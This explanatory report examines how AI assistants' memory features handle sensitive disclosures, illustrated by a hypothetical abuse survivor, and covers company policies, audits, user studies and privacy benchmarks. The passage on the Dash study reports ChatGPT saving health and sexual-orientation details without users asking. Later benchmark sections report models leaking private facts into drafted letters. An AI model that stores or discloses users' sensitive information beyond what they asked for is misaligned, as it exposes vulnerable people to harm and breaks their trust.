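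BetterHelp paid $7.8 million to settle the FTC's case without admitting wrongdoing. About 800,000 customers were eligible for refunds, an average of less than $10 each. The company said it had never given advertisers anything from therapy sessions. The FTC argued that revealing someone's mental health treatment could cause stigma, embarrassment and distress, but it didn't trace what happened to individual customers.

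Storing only a short summary wouldn't have prevented BetterHelp's customers from being targeted with ads, because one yes-or-no answer was enough to target them. An advertiser could use a one-line memory such as "looking for help with depression" more easily than a rambling transcript. Deleting records earlier would have limited how many past customers BetterHelp could include in its uploads, but Facebook would have kept its own copy. The FTC's order therefore required BetterHelp to tell the companies that had received the data to delete it, and to limit how long it kept such data itself. The order also banned BetterHelp from sharing health data for advertising, which addresses the problem more directly than summarizing or deleting records.

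### Partners who use the same screens

Ruth's former partner would probably read her chats by opening her phone or account, rather than by hacking a database or going to court. *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), by Freed, Palmer and colleagues, drew on interviews and focus groups in New York City with 39 survivors of partner abuse and 50 professionals who work with them. Most of the abusers these participants described used no special technical skill. They opened the victim's phone or account and used it as the owner would. Some had bought the phone or paid for the family plan, while others guessed the password, knew it from earlier in the relationship or forced the victim to reveal it.

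Abusers have used access to victims' devices and accounts to follow their movements, read their messages, lock them out of accounts and expose or threaten to expose private information. Discovery is especially dangerous for someone planning to leave. Havron, Freed and colleagues (2019) offered security consultations to 44 survivors in New York and found possible spyware, compromised accounts or risky settings for about half. The participants had sought help, so the proportion is weak evidence about survivors in general.

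Both studies came out years before assistants had memory, and memory could make this kind of search much quicker. Someone with Ruth's old phone could open her memory summary, or ask the assistant what it knows about her and where she has moved, instead of scrolling through months of messages. A summary can therefore be more dangerous at home than a full transcript among hundreds of chats, because it collects the important facts in one place. He would learn much less from an instruction never to publish her address, provided it didn't contain the address.

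Deletion works better against him than against a court or a thief, because he sees only what the app shows and Ruth would have to remove only those copies. Locking chats or keeping them out of her history also helps, unless he can make her open them. But he may notice that something is missing. Domestic abuse charities warn people whose partners monitor them that an empty browsing history can arouse suspicion, and suggest using a safer device instead of wiping everything. The same applies to an assistant, so Ruth would be safer keeping this subject off the kitchen tablet.

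## What deployed assistants store, by their makers' account and by audit

Whether the kitchen tablet would reveal anything about Ruth's former partner depends on which assistant she uses and which settings she has changed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish rules about what their assistants remember, and all three changed their memory features in 2026. Their rules differ most on health and other sensitive subjects. Researchers have compared OpenAI's rules with what ChatGPT had saved about real users, though they studied an older version of its memory.

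### What each company leaves out

Since August 2026 Claude has saved its memories during the conversation as short files, one per topic. By default it leaves out health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and "other similar areas", according to Anthropic. The first time Claude declines to save something for this reason, it shows a notice that lets the user turn sensitive topics on. If they do, Claude saves sensitive details they share from then on, but not earlier ones, and shows a notice each time it saves one. Older versions of the mobile app can't show this notice, so Claude doesn't save sensitive details there. If the user later turns the setting off, Claude removes its sensitive memories.

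Even if the user asks, Claude won't save some facts, including government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status, and it tells the user when it refuses. The rule makes sense because a thief or a hostile official could do a lot of damage with these facts, but it also means some people will have to disclose them repeatedly. An asylum seeker, for example, would have to explain her status every time she asked for help with work or housing.

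It isn't clear how these rules apply to Ruth. Domestic violence isn't on Anthropic's list of sensitive subjects, though it could count as a similar area. But Anthropic lists "the people and places in your work and life" among the everyday things Claude remembers, which could cover her former partner and her new street.

A subject left out of memory remains in the stored chats. Paying users can ask Claude to search their past conversations, and the search is on by default. Ruth could keep sensitive topics out of memory, ask Claude in November what she had told it about her housing, and get back what she said in January.

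OpenAI has given two accounts of how ChatGPT handles sensitive information. In *Your Year with ChatGPT*, a help page about a recap of users' 2025 chats, OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. It gave a similar assurance in its memory FAQ in January 2026. OpenAI has revised the FAQ since introducing locked chats in October, and the current version warns instead that "sensitive information can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT".

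Both statements can be true, because training makes a model less likely to save a diagnosis but can't guarantee that it won't. The warning is more useful to someone like Ruth, since it gives her a reason to check.

Some health information can also reach ChatGPT's memory by design. Users can connect ChatGPT to their medical records or the health data on their phones. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on 19 November 2026, says that if memory is on, conversations using these connections can create memories that shape later chats. To prevent this, a user has to use a temporary chat or turn memory off. OpenAI doesn't train its main models on the connected records, but it may train on conversations that refer to them, depending on the user's settings.

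OpenAI is more cautious with healthcare organisations. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the newer version of memory is off by default, and OpenAI tells their staff not to enter patients' health information when using it, because its HIPAA agreements with these customers don't cover the feature.

Google's rule is mostly about what Gemini infers. Woodward (2026) wrote in Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini tries not to make "proactive assumptions" about sensitive data such as health, though it will discuss the data if the user asks. That doesn't stop Gemini from storing what a user tells it. If Ruth mentions her insomnia in a chat, Gemini can store that without assuming anything. An older Google help page, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, covers notes that users ask Gemini to keep. The only reason it gives for refusing to save one is a possible breach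 of Google's terms. In the European Union and the UK, Google relies on the user's consent for Gemini's memory, and the user can withdraw that consent.

Gemini can also learn things that nobody told it. Its Personal Intelligence feature, which is off by default, draws on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search if the user connects them. Woodward admits that it may handle changes in relationships, such as divorce, poorly and may misinterpret the data. In his example, it infers from hundreds of photos at a golf course that a father is a golfer, when he is only there for his son. It could similarly infer from four years of photos that Ruth's former partner is a member of her family.

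Of these three approaches, Anthropic's does the most for people who never open the settings, because it keeps most sensitive subjects out of memory until they choose otherwise. The drawback is that they have to explain themselves again.

### Deleting the January message

Suppose Ruth has moved and wants to delete what she told ChatGPT about the violence. ChatGPT stores chats separately from the notes it saves from them, so deleting the January chat leaves any saved note in place. If she deletes only the note, ChatGPT can still consult the chat or use it to build a new memory. She has to delete both, along with any later chat in which she or ChatGPT mentioned the violence.

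Turning memory off doesn't do this for her. The option "Delete and turn off memory" clears what the memory summary shows but leaves the chats, and OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may create new memories from them if she turns memory on again. Some accounts have a separate switch for referring to past chats. When a user turns it off, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from those chats for deletion within 30 days but keeps the chats and the saved memories.

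"Don't mention this again" is meant to reduce unwanted mentions, and it leaves the original in place. That may be all Ruth wants while she is planning a birthday party, but OpenAI doesn't promise that the mentions will stop completely.

Ruth would also find it hard to check her work. The memory summary is an overview, and OpenAI warns that it may omit details "unsuitable for the summary". The list of sources that can appear under an answer may also be incomplete. She might find no mention of the violence in either place even though ChatGPT still had access to that information.

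Anthropic made deletion less automatic when it changed Claude's memory. The old version summarized the user's chats and updated the summary every 24 hours, so a deleted chat's contents dropped out within a day. In the new version, Anthropic says, memories remain after the user deletes the chat they came from, and the user has to delete them separately. Individual memories are now easier to read and correct, but a user who remembers the old version may delete a chat and assume its memories are gone too. Pausing memory keeps everything already stored, including sensitive topics, while resetting it permanently deletes all memories.

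For information that Gemini found in a connected app, Google tells users to delete every chat containing it and disconnect the app. If they do only one of these, Gemini may find the information again in an old chat or in the app. Ruth would therefore have to disconnect all of Gmail to keep Gemini away from one email. She could delete the email itself, but Gemini might not reflect the change for days.

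Feedback creates another copy of a chat, and few people would expect a thumbs-up to affect how long their chat is kept. If Ruth had clicked the thumbs-up button under a draft from Claude, Anthropic would keep the data associated with that click for five years. Google may collect the last 24 hours of a user's chats along with their feedback, even if they have told Gemini not to keep their activity. Trained staff review this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years, as it does other reviewed chats.

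If a user allows training, Anthropic may also keep their chats for up to five years in a form that doesn't identify them. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but doesn't remove it from models that Anthropic has already trained or is training.

### Temporary, incognito and locked chats

It is easier to keep something out of memory from the start. All three companies offer a type of chat that does this, though each still keeps a copy of the conversation for a while. ChatGPT's locked chats, by contrast, hide a conversation that the user wants to keep.

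| Type of chat | Uses existing memories | Adds to memory | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat | Only if the user chooses "Personalized" | No | OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days |
| Claude incognito chat | No | No | Anthropic keeps a copy for 30 days by default |
| Claude chat with memory off | No | No | The chat stays in the history, where Claude can search it |
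| Gemini temporary chat | No | No | Google keeps a copy with the account for 72 hours |
| ChatGPT locked chat | Yes | Only for other locked chats | The chat stays in the account behind a PIN |

The differences matter on a shared tablet. If Ruth's son opens a personalised temporary chat in her account, ChatGPT can use her memories to answer him. An unpersonalised one avoids that, but according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, it also ignores custom instructions, the standing directions a user writes for the assistant, so a rule such as "Never publish my address" wouldn't apply. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says that an incognito chat with Claude ignores memory but can still read the preferences in the user's profile, so the rule would still work if Ruth had written it there.

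Users can also undo the protection by accident. Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, which ChatGPT may then use for memory even if the chat began without personalisation. Claude users can't save an incognito chat to their history, which is safer, but Ruth would lose her letter if she closed the window before copying it.

OpenAI introduced locked chats in October 2026 for people who share a screen or device. Locked chats disappear from the ordinary history and search, and open with a four-digit PIN. Tronco (2026), in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*, notes that locking adds no separate encryption and doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps a chat or whether it may train on it. OpenAI's legal obligations also stay the same, so a lock can keep a visiting relative out of a chat but won't protect it from a court order.

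Even the relative may be able to get around the lock. Locking January's chat doesn't erase memories ChatGPT had already saved from it, so someone using the tablet could ask the assistant about them. If the finished letter was already in Space, ChatGPT's area for saved files, it stays visible there. On some phones, the phone's unlock method also opens locked chats, so the PIN offers little protection from someone who knows the phone's passcode. If Ruth forgets the PIN, resetting it permanently deletes every locked chat and any memories that exist only in those chats.

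### What ChatGPT had saved about 65 people

Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, a research recruitment website. Each had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and held at least 100 conversations with it. The participants used their right under the GDPR to get a copy of their ChatGPT data, then donated it.

At that time, ChatGPT saved memories with a tool called "bio", which left a confirmation in the chat record. The researchers searched for these confirmations and traced each one to the user message that prompted it. They found 2,050 entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 participants. The conversations with these entries contained 22,971 user messages, so ChatGPT saved something after about one in 11 of them.

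The researchers searched the users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "save" to see who had initiated each memory. They found a request for only 84 entries, hence the figure of 96%. The search may have missed some requests, since the phrases they list are English and 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But even if it missed two requests for every one it found, ChatGPT would have saved about 88% of the memories without being asked.

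Dash and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each entry using definitions from the GDPR. It labeled 28% of the entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data. Among the 65 people with memories, 54% had at least one special-category entry. Health was the most common subject, with ChatGPT saving health data for 35% of these people. It had saved the sexual orientation of 17%.

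In one case, a woman described her weight and symptoms and asked if she might have diabetes. ChatGPT saved her age, her obesity classification, her hunger, frequent urination and burning feet, and a high blood sugar test result. It could have answered her question without saving any of that. Another memory recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little immediate access to their doctors and little money.

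These findings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it trains ChatGPT not to save such information unless asked. GPT-4o classified 151 entries as containing special-category data, but the search found only 84 requests to remember or forget anything. Even if all 84 requests had concerned sensitive subjects, ChatGPT would have saved at least 67 sensitive entries without a detected request.

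That calculation depends on GPT-4o's labels, which are the study's main weakness. Two of the researchers labelled 100 English entries. Their labels matched each other 88% of the time, but matched GPT-4o's only 73% of the time on average. Labelling errors matter most for the percentages of people, because each person had about 32 entries on average and one wrong label was enough to count someone as having health data in memory. The 35% could therefore be too high.

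The 28% figure for personal data, however, is almost certainly too low under the GDPR, which counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data. That should cover nearly every note about the user in a ChatGPT account, including their taste in music.

GPT-4o also checked the entries for the user's state of mind, which the legal categories largely don't cover. It found this in 52% of them, and its labels agreed with the researchers' much better here, at 93%. Most of these entries recorded what the person wanted, such as to make "meaningful changes in his life". Only 14% recorded emotions, but one of these described a user as lonely despite having friends and family.

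Most of the memories were reasonably faithful to the conversations. On average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier memories. Shared words don't guarantee the right meaning, so the researchers also had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from what the user had said. It rated 77% as stated directly or fairly paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of that 9% may have come from uploaded files, which GPT-4o couldn't see. Others were small assumptions, as when a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. A similar assumption about Ruth's marriage or mental health would matter more.

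The participants don't represent ChatGPT's users. Nearly all lived in Europe or the United States, 58 of the 80 were men, and two-thirds were under 35. The study also covers only saved memories, not the memory system OpenAI introduced in June 2026, so the 96% and 35% don't measure what ChatGPT saves today. The study's method would probably miss much of that, because it depends on confirmations that the old tool left in the chats.

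In one experiment, Dash and colleagues trained other models to imitate ChatGPT's memory, then had them write a memory for every message instead of the few that ChatGPT had picked. The share of memories with personal data rose from 28% to between 32% and 35%. This suggests that if an assistant drew on more of the conversation, the share would rise modestly, but the amount of personal data would grow much faster because there would be far more memories.

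Dash and colleagues also tested a tool that rewrites a question before the user sends it, for example by turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies to quit. The researchers compared ChatGPT's answers to 36 original questions with its answers to the rewritten versions, and judged the new answers as useful about nine times in ten. But one rewrite of the diabetes question dropped all the symptoms, leaving nothing to base an answer on. Ruth could ask in general terms how to write a transfer request, but the problem in January was a letter that left out the details.

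### Notes that ChatGPT keeps for safety

Ruth can't turn off all of ChatGPT's memory. Suppose she writes one night that she can't see the point of going on, and a week later opens a new chat to ask about the strength of her sleeping tablets. The second question looks ordinary unless ChatGPT can draw on the first message. OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026 for cases like this. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and ChatGPT can use them to answer more carefully, by withholding risky details or pointing her to sources of help.

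OpenAI says it uses the summaries only when they bear on a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much of the past to consider and for how long. OpenAI hasn't published how long the "limited time" is, though whether a note lasts a week or a year would make a considerable difference to Ruth.

OpenAI tested the update on difficult conversations written to resemble dangerous situations. When the warning signs came from separate conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within one long conversation, the improvements were 50% and 16%, respectively. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to give more weight to context, so the summaries may not account for all of the improvement.

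The percentages are also hard to interpret without the rates of safe responses before and after the update. If they describe relative change, an improvement of 39% could mean a rise from 20% to 28%, which would leave most responses unsafe, or from 70% to 97%. The figures are good evidence that the update helped in OpenAI's own tests, but they don't measure how often ChatGPT responds safely to people in real danger.

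OpenAI also rated the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, with average scores of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI describes them as generally accurate, but some could still be badly wrong. If the scale starts at 1, an average of 4.34 could mean that most summaries had trivial flaws, or that about five in six were perfect and the rest scored 1. A summary that turned Ruth's "I suppose so, sometimes" into a plan to kill herself could make ChatGPT respond as if she were in immediate danger when she asked about her tablets.

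OpenAI found that in everyday chats, people had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't make ordinary conversations worse, but it doesn't show whether people would want ChatGPT to keep the summaries.

According to OpenAI, neither turning memory off nor using an unpersonalised temporary chat prevents this use of past conversations. Safety may justify overriding the user's choice, but the settings alone could easily lead Ruth to think she was starting afresh. Safety summaries don't appear in the places where OpenAI tells users to look for remembered information, so if the note about March is wrong, she has no obvious way to find or correct it.

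## User studies of assistants that remember

In January, Ruth's assistant didn't say whether it would remember what she told it. A warning that it would might have led her to leave out the violence and send a weaker letter. It might also have reassured her that she wouldn't have to explain it again. Researchers have looked for both reactions, mostly in small studies. What people say they want from memory doesn't always match how much they disclose or how they feel afterwards. For example, someone can enjoy talking to a chatbot that remembers and still tell it less.

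### A chatbot that promises to forget

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested the effect of a chatbot saying in advance whether it will remember a conversation. In the study, 127 people in the United States chatted with it twice, about a day apart, typically for three or four minutes. The chatbot told 63 of them it was a friendly stranger that wouldn't remember the conversation. It told the other 64 it was a companion that would, and in the second session it displayed the first chat above the new one.

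In one session the chatbot asked four emotional questions, including whether any losses or broken relationships still caused the person pain. In the other it asked about things like books, music and cooking. Half of the participants, chosen at random, got the emotional questions first. The questions were the same for everyone, and a language model wrote only the replies acknowledging each answer. The table shows participants' average ratings of the emotional session on a scale from 1 to 7.

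| When the emotional questions came | What the chatbot promised | Comfort | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First session | To forget | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| First session | To remember | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Second session | To forget | 6.0 | 4.8 |
| Second session | To remember | 5.9 | 5.7 |

People who got the emotional questions immediately were more comfortable with the chatbot that would forget. One wrote that since it wouldn't remember anything, they "YOLO'd and shared personal info". Among people who had talked about their hobbies the day before, comfort hardly differed between the two chatbots, but those with the chatbot that remembered enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to continue. One of them said that starting with safe topics had made it easier to open up.

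People can feel comfortable with a chatbot without disclosing more to it. Both groups rated themselves about equally honest. In the emotional session, answers averaged 86 words with the chatbot that would forget and 73 with the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Cox and colleagues didn't read the answers, so they can't tell whether anyone revealed more.

The two chatbots also differed in more than memory. The "stranger" said that forgetting would help it stay free of judgement, which may have been reassuring in itself. Every chatbot in the experiment said whether it would remember, so the promise to forget may have relaxed people, or the promise to remember may have made them wary. The evidence that the gap in comfort disappears is weaker than the evidence that it exists, because there were only about 32 people for each combination of promise and order.

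The chatbot's promise to forget was false. The researchers logged every message to fix faults and count words, though they didn't inspect the content. People therefore felt safer because of what the chatbot told them. A company could get the same effect by calling a chat temporary while keeping a copy for a month.

By November, Ruth has been using her assistant for ordinary things for months, so she may resemble the people who started with hobbies. If so, a reminder that it remembers might bother her less than it would have in January, even though it now holds much more about her. Two short chats can't show whether people's caution fades like this over a year.

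### Whether people tell it more

In an earlier study, *Understanding the Impact of Long-Term Memory on Self-Disclosure* (2024), Jo, Jeong and colleagues looked at what people disclosed in ordinary use of CareCall. This chatbot phones isolated people in South Korea once a week for a two- or three-minute chat. Most of its users were middle-aged or older, lived alone and had low incomes. At first, CareCall remembered nothing from earlier calls. In September 2022, its developers added a memory that summarises what users have said about their health, meals, sleep, pets and the places they have visited.

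Jo and colleagues analysed 1,252 calls, comparing 66 people whose chatbot had memory with 81 whose chatbot didn't, and interviewed nine users of the version with memory. Those whose chatbot remembered gave more detail about their health, and they disclosed more as they experienced more follow-ups on earlier calls. Many also reacted more warmly and found the chatbot personal and supportive.

Some users lost interest, however, when the chatbot kept asking about a chronic illness, and sensitive health topics raised privacy concerns. A chatbot that asks about the same condition every week makes people repeat themselves, which memory is supposed to prevent. It would help if the chatbot also remembered that the condition is unlikely to have changed.

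Users weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The chatbot's questions could also explain part of the result. If the chatbot remembers a health problem and asks about it, the person will probably say more about their health, even if they feel no more inclined to confide.

CareCall was designed to get people to say more. Local officials monitored the recordings and contacted users who were skipping meals, sleeping badly or unwell, so disclosing a problem could lead to help. If Ruth's assistant asked every week about her former partner, by contrast, it would mostly add to the record.

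Mentioning what it remembers may also help a chatbot convince people that it has understood them. Jo and colleagues describe an experiment by Cox and others in which people found a chatbot more engaging and intelligent when it quoted or paraphrased what they had said before, but also worried more about privacy. When it referred to their words only indirectly, they doubted that it understood and were reluctant to give details of their health habits. If an assistant silently uses Ruth's disclosure to protect her, she might therefore think it has forgotten what she said.

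In a larger US study, the effect of memory is also hard to separate from that of the rest of the conversation. Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management*, examined 4,415 phone calls between an AI agent and 4,189 patients, whose average age was 72. Calls were about two and a half minutes longer for each additional memory the agent used. Being remembered may have encouraged patients to talk, or longer calls may have given the agent more chances to bring up memories. Among calls that patients stayed on to the end, the difference was only about half a minute.

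Patients rated calls no higher when the agent used more memories. The study could easily have missed a benefit, since the agent used memory in only 250 calls and asked for ratings only at the end of completed calls. Most of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, the company behind the agent. The researchers treat longer calls as a sign of engagement, but a patient may stay on the line out of interest, politeness or confusion.

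### How people fare

*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured stress as well as opinions. In the trial, 60 adults from a university community discussed recent stressful events with a chatbot roughly every two days for four weeks. Half used a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations. The other half used one that also received data from a smart ring about their sleep, heart rate and activity. The trial therefore compared two kinds of memory and didn't include a chatbot that forgot.

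In the final questionnaire, 40.7% of the ring group praised the chatbot's memory or its use of data, compared with nobody in the other group. The ring group was also more likely to praise tailored answers (44.4% versus 14.3%). One participant liked not having to explain too much about how they felt. People hope that an assistant that remembers their disclosures will spare them this explaining, but in this study much of the benefit probably came from the ring data.

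About a quarter of each group still complained that the chatbot forgot earlier conversations. In the group without rings, it mentioned an earlier event in only 0.5% of sessions and a coping technique from an earlier session in 2.1%. When one participant asked what they had discussed about their father, the chatbot answered vaguely. It had only a short summary of their conversations and rarely drew on it. An assistant like this would serve Ruth badly, because she would have to repeat herself even though someone else could find a record of what she had said.

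The trial didn't establish that either kind of memory reduced stress. On a scale from 0 to 40, average stress fell from 23.9 to 20.5 in the ring group and from 22.4 to 21.6 in the other, but the difference between these declines could be due to chance. The ring group also started higher, so some of its larger fall might have happened anyway. With only 30 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. People's mood improved during sessions with both chatbots.

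Shimgekar and colleagues also excluded anyone who reported a mental health diagnosis or substantial distress. This was a sensible precaution for an experimental chatbot, but it left out many of the people whose disclosures are most sensitive. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and wearing a new ring could itself have changed how participants thought about stress.

### What users say they want

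Users disagree about what a chatbot should remember even when they use it for similar reasons. In *Customizing Emotional Support*, Zheng, Gui and colleagues (2025) had 22 lonely people in China build their own chatbots and use them for seven to ten days. In interviews afterwards, six wanted to remove conversations about bad experiences or feelings so that the chatbot wouldn't bring them up again. Another six wanted it to keep everything, and one of them argued that real relationships include hard times as well as good ones.

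One participant who wanted some things removed suggested a compromise: letting users block a memory for a while and restore it later. This would suit people whose feelings about a subject change. It might also have spared the karaoke singer whom Guo and colleagues interviewed from a question about her low mood. Ruth could block memories about her former partner while she plans the party and restore them if she has to appeal.

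But a blocked memory would still be stored, and if Ruth forgot to restore it, the assistant might not warn her about the street sign in her photograph. The suggestion also came from a design exercise, so nobody tried it in daily life.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports what 18 people in China, mostly students, said about ChatGPT's memory. They wanted to keep some private information out of it, such as ID numbers, bank details, unpublished research, political views and home addresses. The examples don't include abuse or illness, which may be because many participants used ChatGPT for coursework. This doesn't mean they would have been happy for it to store such things.

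The same people differed in what they wanted from memory. One wanted ChatGPT to "remember what was confided" if they used it as a confidant. Another wanted nothing carried over from one task to the next. Some asked for memories that expire after a set time, or for something like a browser's incognito window, which all three big assistants now offer in some form. One doubted that deleting a memory would remove it from the company's database.

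Many participants misunderstood how memory worked. Some thought ChatGPT remembered things only within a single conversation, and others thought it learned from their chats by training on them. One had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Cox and colleagues found that people are more comfortable with emotional questions when they believe a chatbot will forget, so a user who wrongly believes this may confide things they would otherwise keep to themselves. Telling an assistant a secret is therefore only weak evidence that someone agreed to let it remember.

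People may also treat other people's secrets differently from their own. *Mapping Caregiver Needs to AI Chatbot Design* (2025), a study of people caring for relatives with dementia, quotes a caregiver who didn't mind telling a chatbot about their own mental health but would protect their relative's privacy "100%". The caregiver also felt some privacy in using a chatbot that had no prior information about either of them. Memory would gradually remove that advantage. Ruth's account of the violence also involves her son, who has never had a say in whether the assistant should keep it.

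### When the assistant forgets

The closest study of how people feel when a chatbot forgets something personal is a master's thesis, *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions* (Danisan, 2026). Danisan looked for people who had shared personal things with a chatbot and could remember it forgetting something important, and interviewed 12 users of ChatGPT and Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters.

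Ten participants said they had felt annoyed or frustrated. Six described stronger feelings, such as hurt, disappointment or sadness, when the chatbot forgot something personal. One compared it to a sister forgetting their birthday. Another said it would feel as though they had shared something important and the chatbot wasn't listening. But one participant felt slight disappointment for perhaps "a millisecond" and didn't mind repeating things to a robot.

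The assistant's forgetting also affected what some participants disclosed later. Three became less open or gave fewer details, while two said it made no difference or that they were more open. If the more cautious reaction is common, people may eventually tell an assistant that forgets less about themselves. That could protect their privacy, but they would also get worse help whenever the missing details mattered.

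One case resembles Ruth's letter. A participant had been in a small car crash and told ChatGPT which driver they were, but it kept writing the letter from the other driver's point of view. The participant was frustrated, but the more serious risk was sending an inaccurate letter.

Danisan's study can't show how common these reactions are, because it sought out people with a memorable failure to describe. Some participants described what would hurt them rather than something that had happened. Several of the failures involved a chatbot losing track of a role-play or an instruction. Danisan didn't try to establish the technical causes, so it isn't clear how many of these problems memory between conversations would have fixed.

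Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, studied 14,081 posts and comments written from 2017 to the start of 2021 on a forum for users of Replika, a companion app. Users complained that their companions forgot a partner's name or repeatedly asked about relatives who had died. Forgetting a painful subject evidently doesn't keep it out of the conversation, because a chatbot with no record of a death has nothing to stop it from asking about the person. An assistant with no record of Ruth's past could suggest that she ask her partner to help with the party. A short instruction not to bring up partners would prevent this.

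In December 2020 a Replika update wiped out much of what companions had built up with their users. Posts tripled in the following weeks, and Vidler and Middleweek describe the reaction as grief. Across the whole period, 866 posts and comments, about 6% of the total, concerned lost progress of this kind.

Software sorted the posts by keyword and scored their wording from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), so these figures don't measure how distressed people were. Posts about lost progress averaged 0.067, very slightly positive, but that average can hide a good deal of unhappiness. Someone who writes that they loved the companion they lost, for example, uses a positive word to describe a loss. The posts also come from people attached enough to the app to discuss it on a fan forum.

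No study appears to measure, on an established scale, users' distress when an assistant forgets a sensitive disclosure. Danisan notes that earlier research hadn't looked closely at how users respond emotionally to these failures, and *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) says that long-term research on AI mental health support remains scarce. Shimgekar and colleagues used a stress scale but had no chatbot without memory for comparison. Danisan asked about forgetting but didn't use a scale. The case that repeating a disclosure to an assistant does serious harm therefore still depends on interviews, forum posts and comparisons with people retelling their stories to human services.

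## Tests of how models use remembered disclosures

An assistant has to use what it remembers to spare Ruth from repeating herself, but it can use it badly. It might mention the violence in the wrong letter, bring it up while she plans a party, or push her towards therapy before she is ready. Researchers mostly test for such mistakes by giving a model notes about an invented user, asking it for something, and having another model judge the answer. This lets them run thousands of tests, but the results depend on how they wrote the cases and how accurately the second model grades the answers. Many of the models they tested date from 2025, so the kinds of mistake are a better guide to current assistants than the exact error rates.

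### Letters that disclose too much

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested requests much like Ruth's in January. The researchers invented ten people, each with about 147 remembered facts about subjects such as health, money, housing and relationships. They asked models to write messages on their behalf to landlords, doctors, employers and others. For each message, GPT-5 judged which facts were necessary and which were out of place. It answered in turn as someone who guards their privacy closely, someone pragmatic about it and someone unconcerned. The researchers counted only facts on which all three answers agreed.

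Some of the messages the model drafted would have done serious harm if sent. One message to a landlord, meant to negotiate a lease, mentioned the tenant's suspended nursing licence. Another, to an employer's benefits office, included the case number of an employee's divorce.

| Model | Private facts revealed at least once | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
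| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The middle column shows a worst case, because it counts a fact as revealed if it appeared in even one wrong message across all the tasks, with five attempts at each. In one attempt at one task, GPT-5 revealed 0.1% of the private facts. Over 40 tasks the share rose to 9.6%, and with five attempts at each task it reached 25.1%.

Small risks add up for anyone who uses an assistant often. If a model has an independent probability $p$ of revealing a fact in each message it writes, the probability that it reveals the fact at least once in $n$ messages is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 1%, that is about a third after 40 messages, which Ruth could easily send in a year.

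The models were better at choosing the right subject than the right details. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 82% of the financial facts it needed, but over five attempts it also revealed 14% of those it should have withheld. Ruth's housing letter has to mention the danger from her former partner, but a model with this weakness might add her injuries and sleeping problems. The model couldn't add those details if the assistant had stored only a line about the danger. Mireshghallah and colleagues also found that GPT-5 revealed more as they added irrelevant private facts to its memory, while the share of necessary facts it included stayed the same.

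*Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the same test to show that further training for an innocent purpose, such as making a model more helpful, can leave the model less able to tell which memories belong in a message. In its example, a model brings up an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

### Memories in the wrong conversation

Models can also bring irrelevant memories into answers that only the user will see. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models for this cross-domain leakage, using 200 cases in which someone asks about one part of their life while the model's notes also cover others. The median failure rate was 53%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 4%, and a version of Qwen3 had the highest, at 91%. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 18% of the cases, and Gemini 3 Pro failed about 60%.

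These figures don't mean that memories intrude on half of everyday chats, because the researchers used software to search for cases that would make models fail, then kept those that also worked on models outside the search. They asked each question three times and failed the model if any answer leaked a memory. With only one answer counted per case, the median failure rate is 28%. The judge was also strict. A person who marked 52 of the answers agreed with only about two-thirds of the failures it had found.

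The memories did cause most of the leaks, though. When Pulipaka and colleagues replaced them with notes from other cases, failure rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of their original levels. The worst combination was a health question paired with memories of the person's education and formative experiences.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without memory. It used 1,700 questions written for 20 users, whose long conversations came from an existing collection. For example, one test question for a user who often talked about cooking was about the difference between two web protocols. Across six models and four memory systems, adding memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%.

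On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini scored almost 100 out of 100 without memory, 78 with a simple system that retrieves related passages, and between 38 and 48 with three more elaborate systems. A model without memory can hardly fail this part because it has no information about the user to bring up. The overall drop should also be interpreted with some caution, because just over half the questions measured how similar a model's answers to related questions were, and some similarity is a normal result of tailoring answers to the same person.

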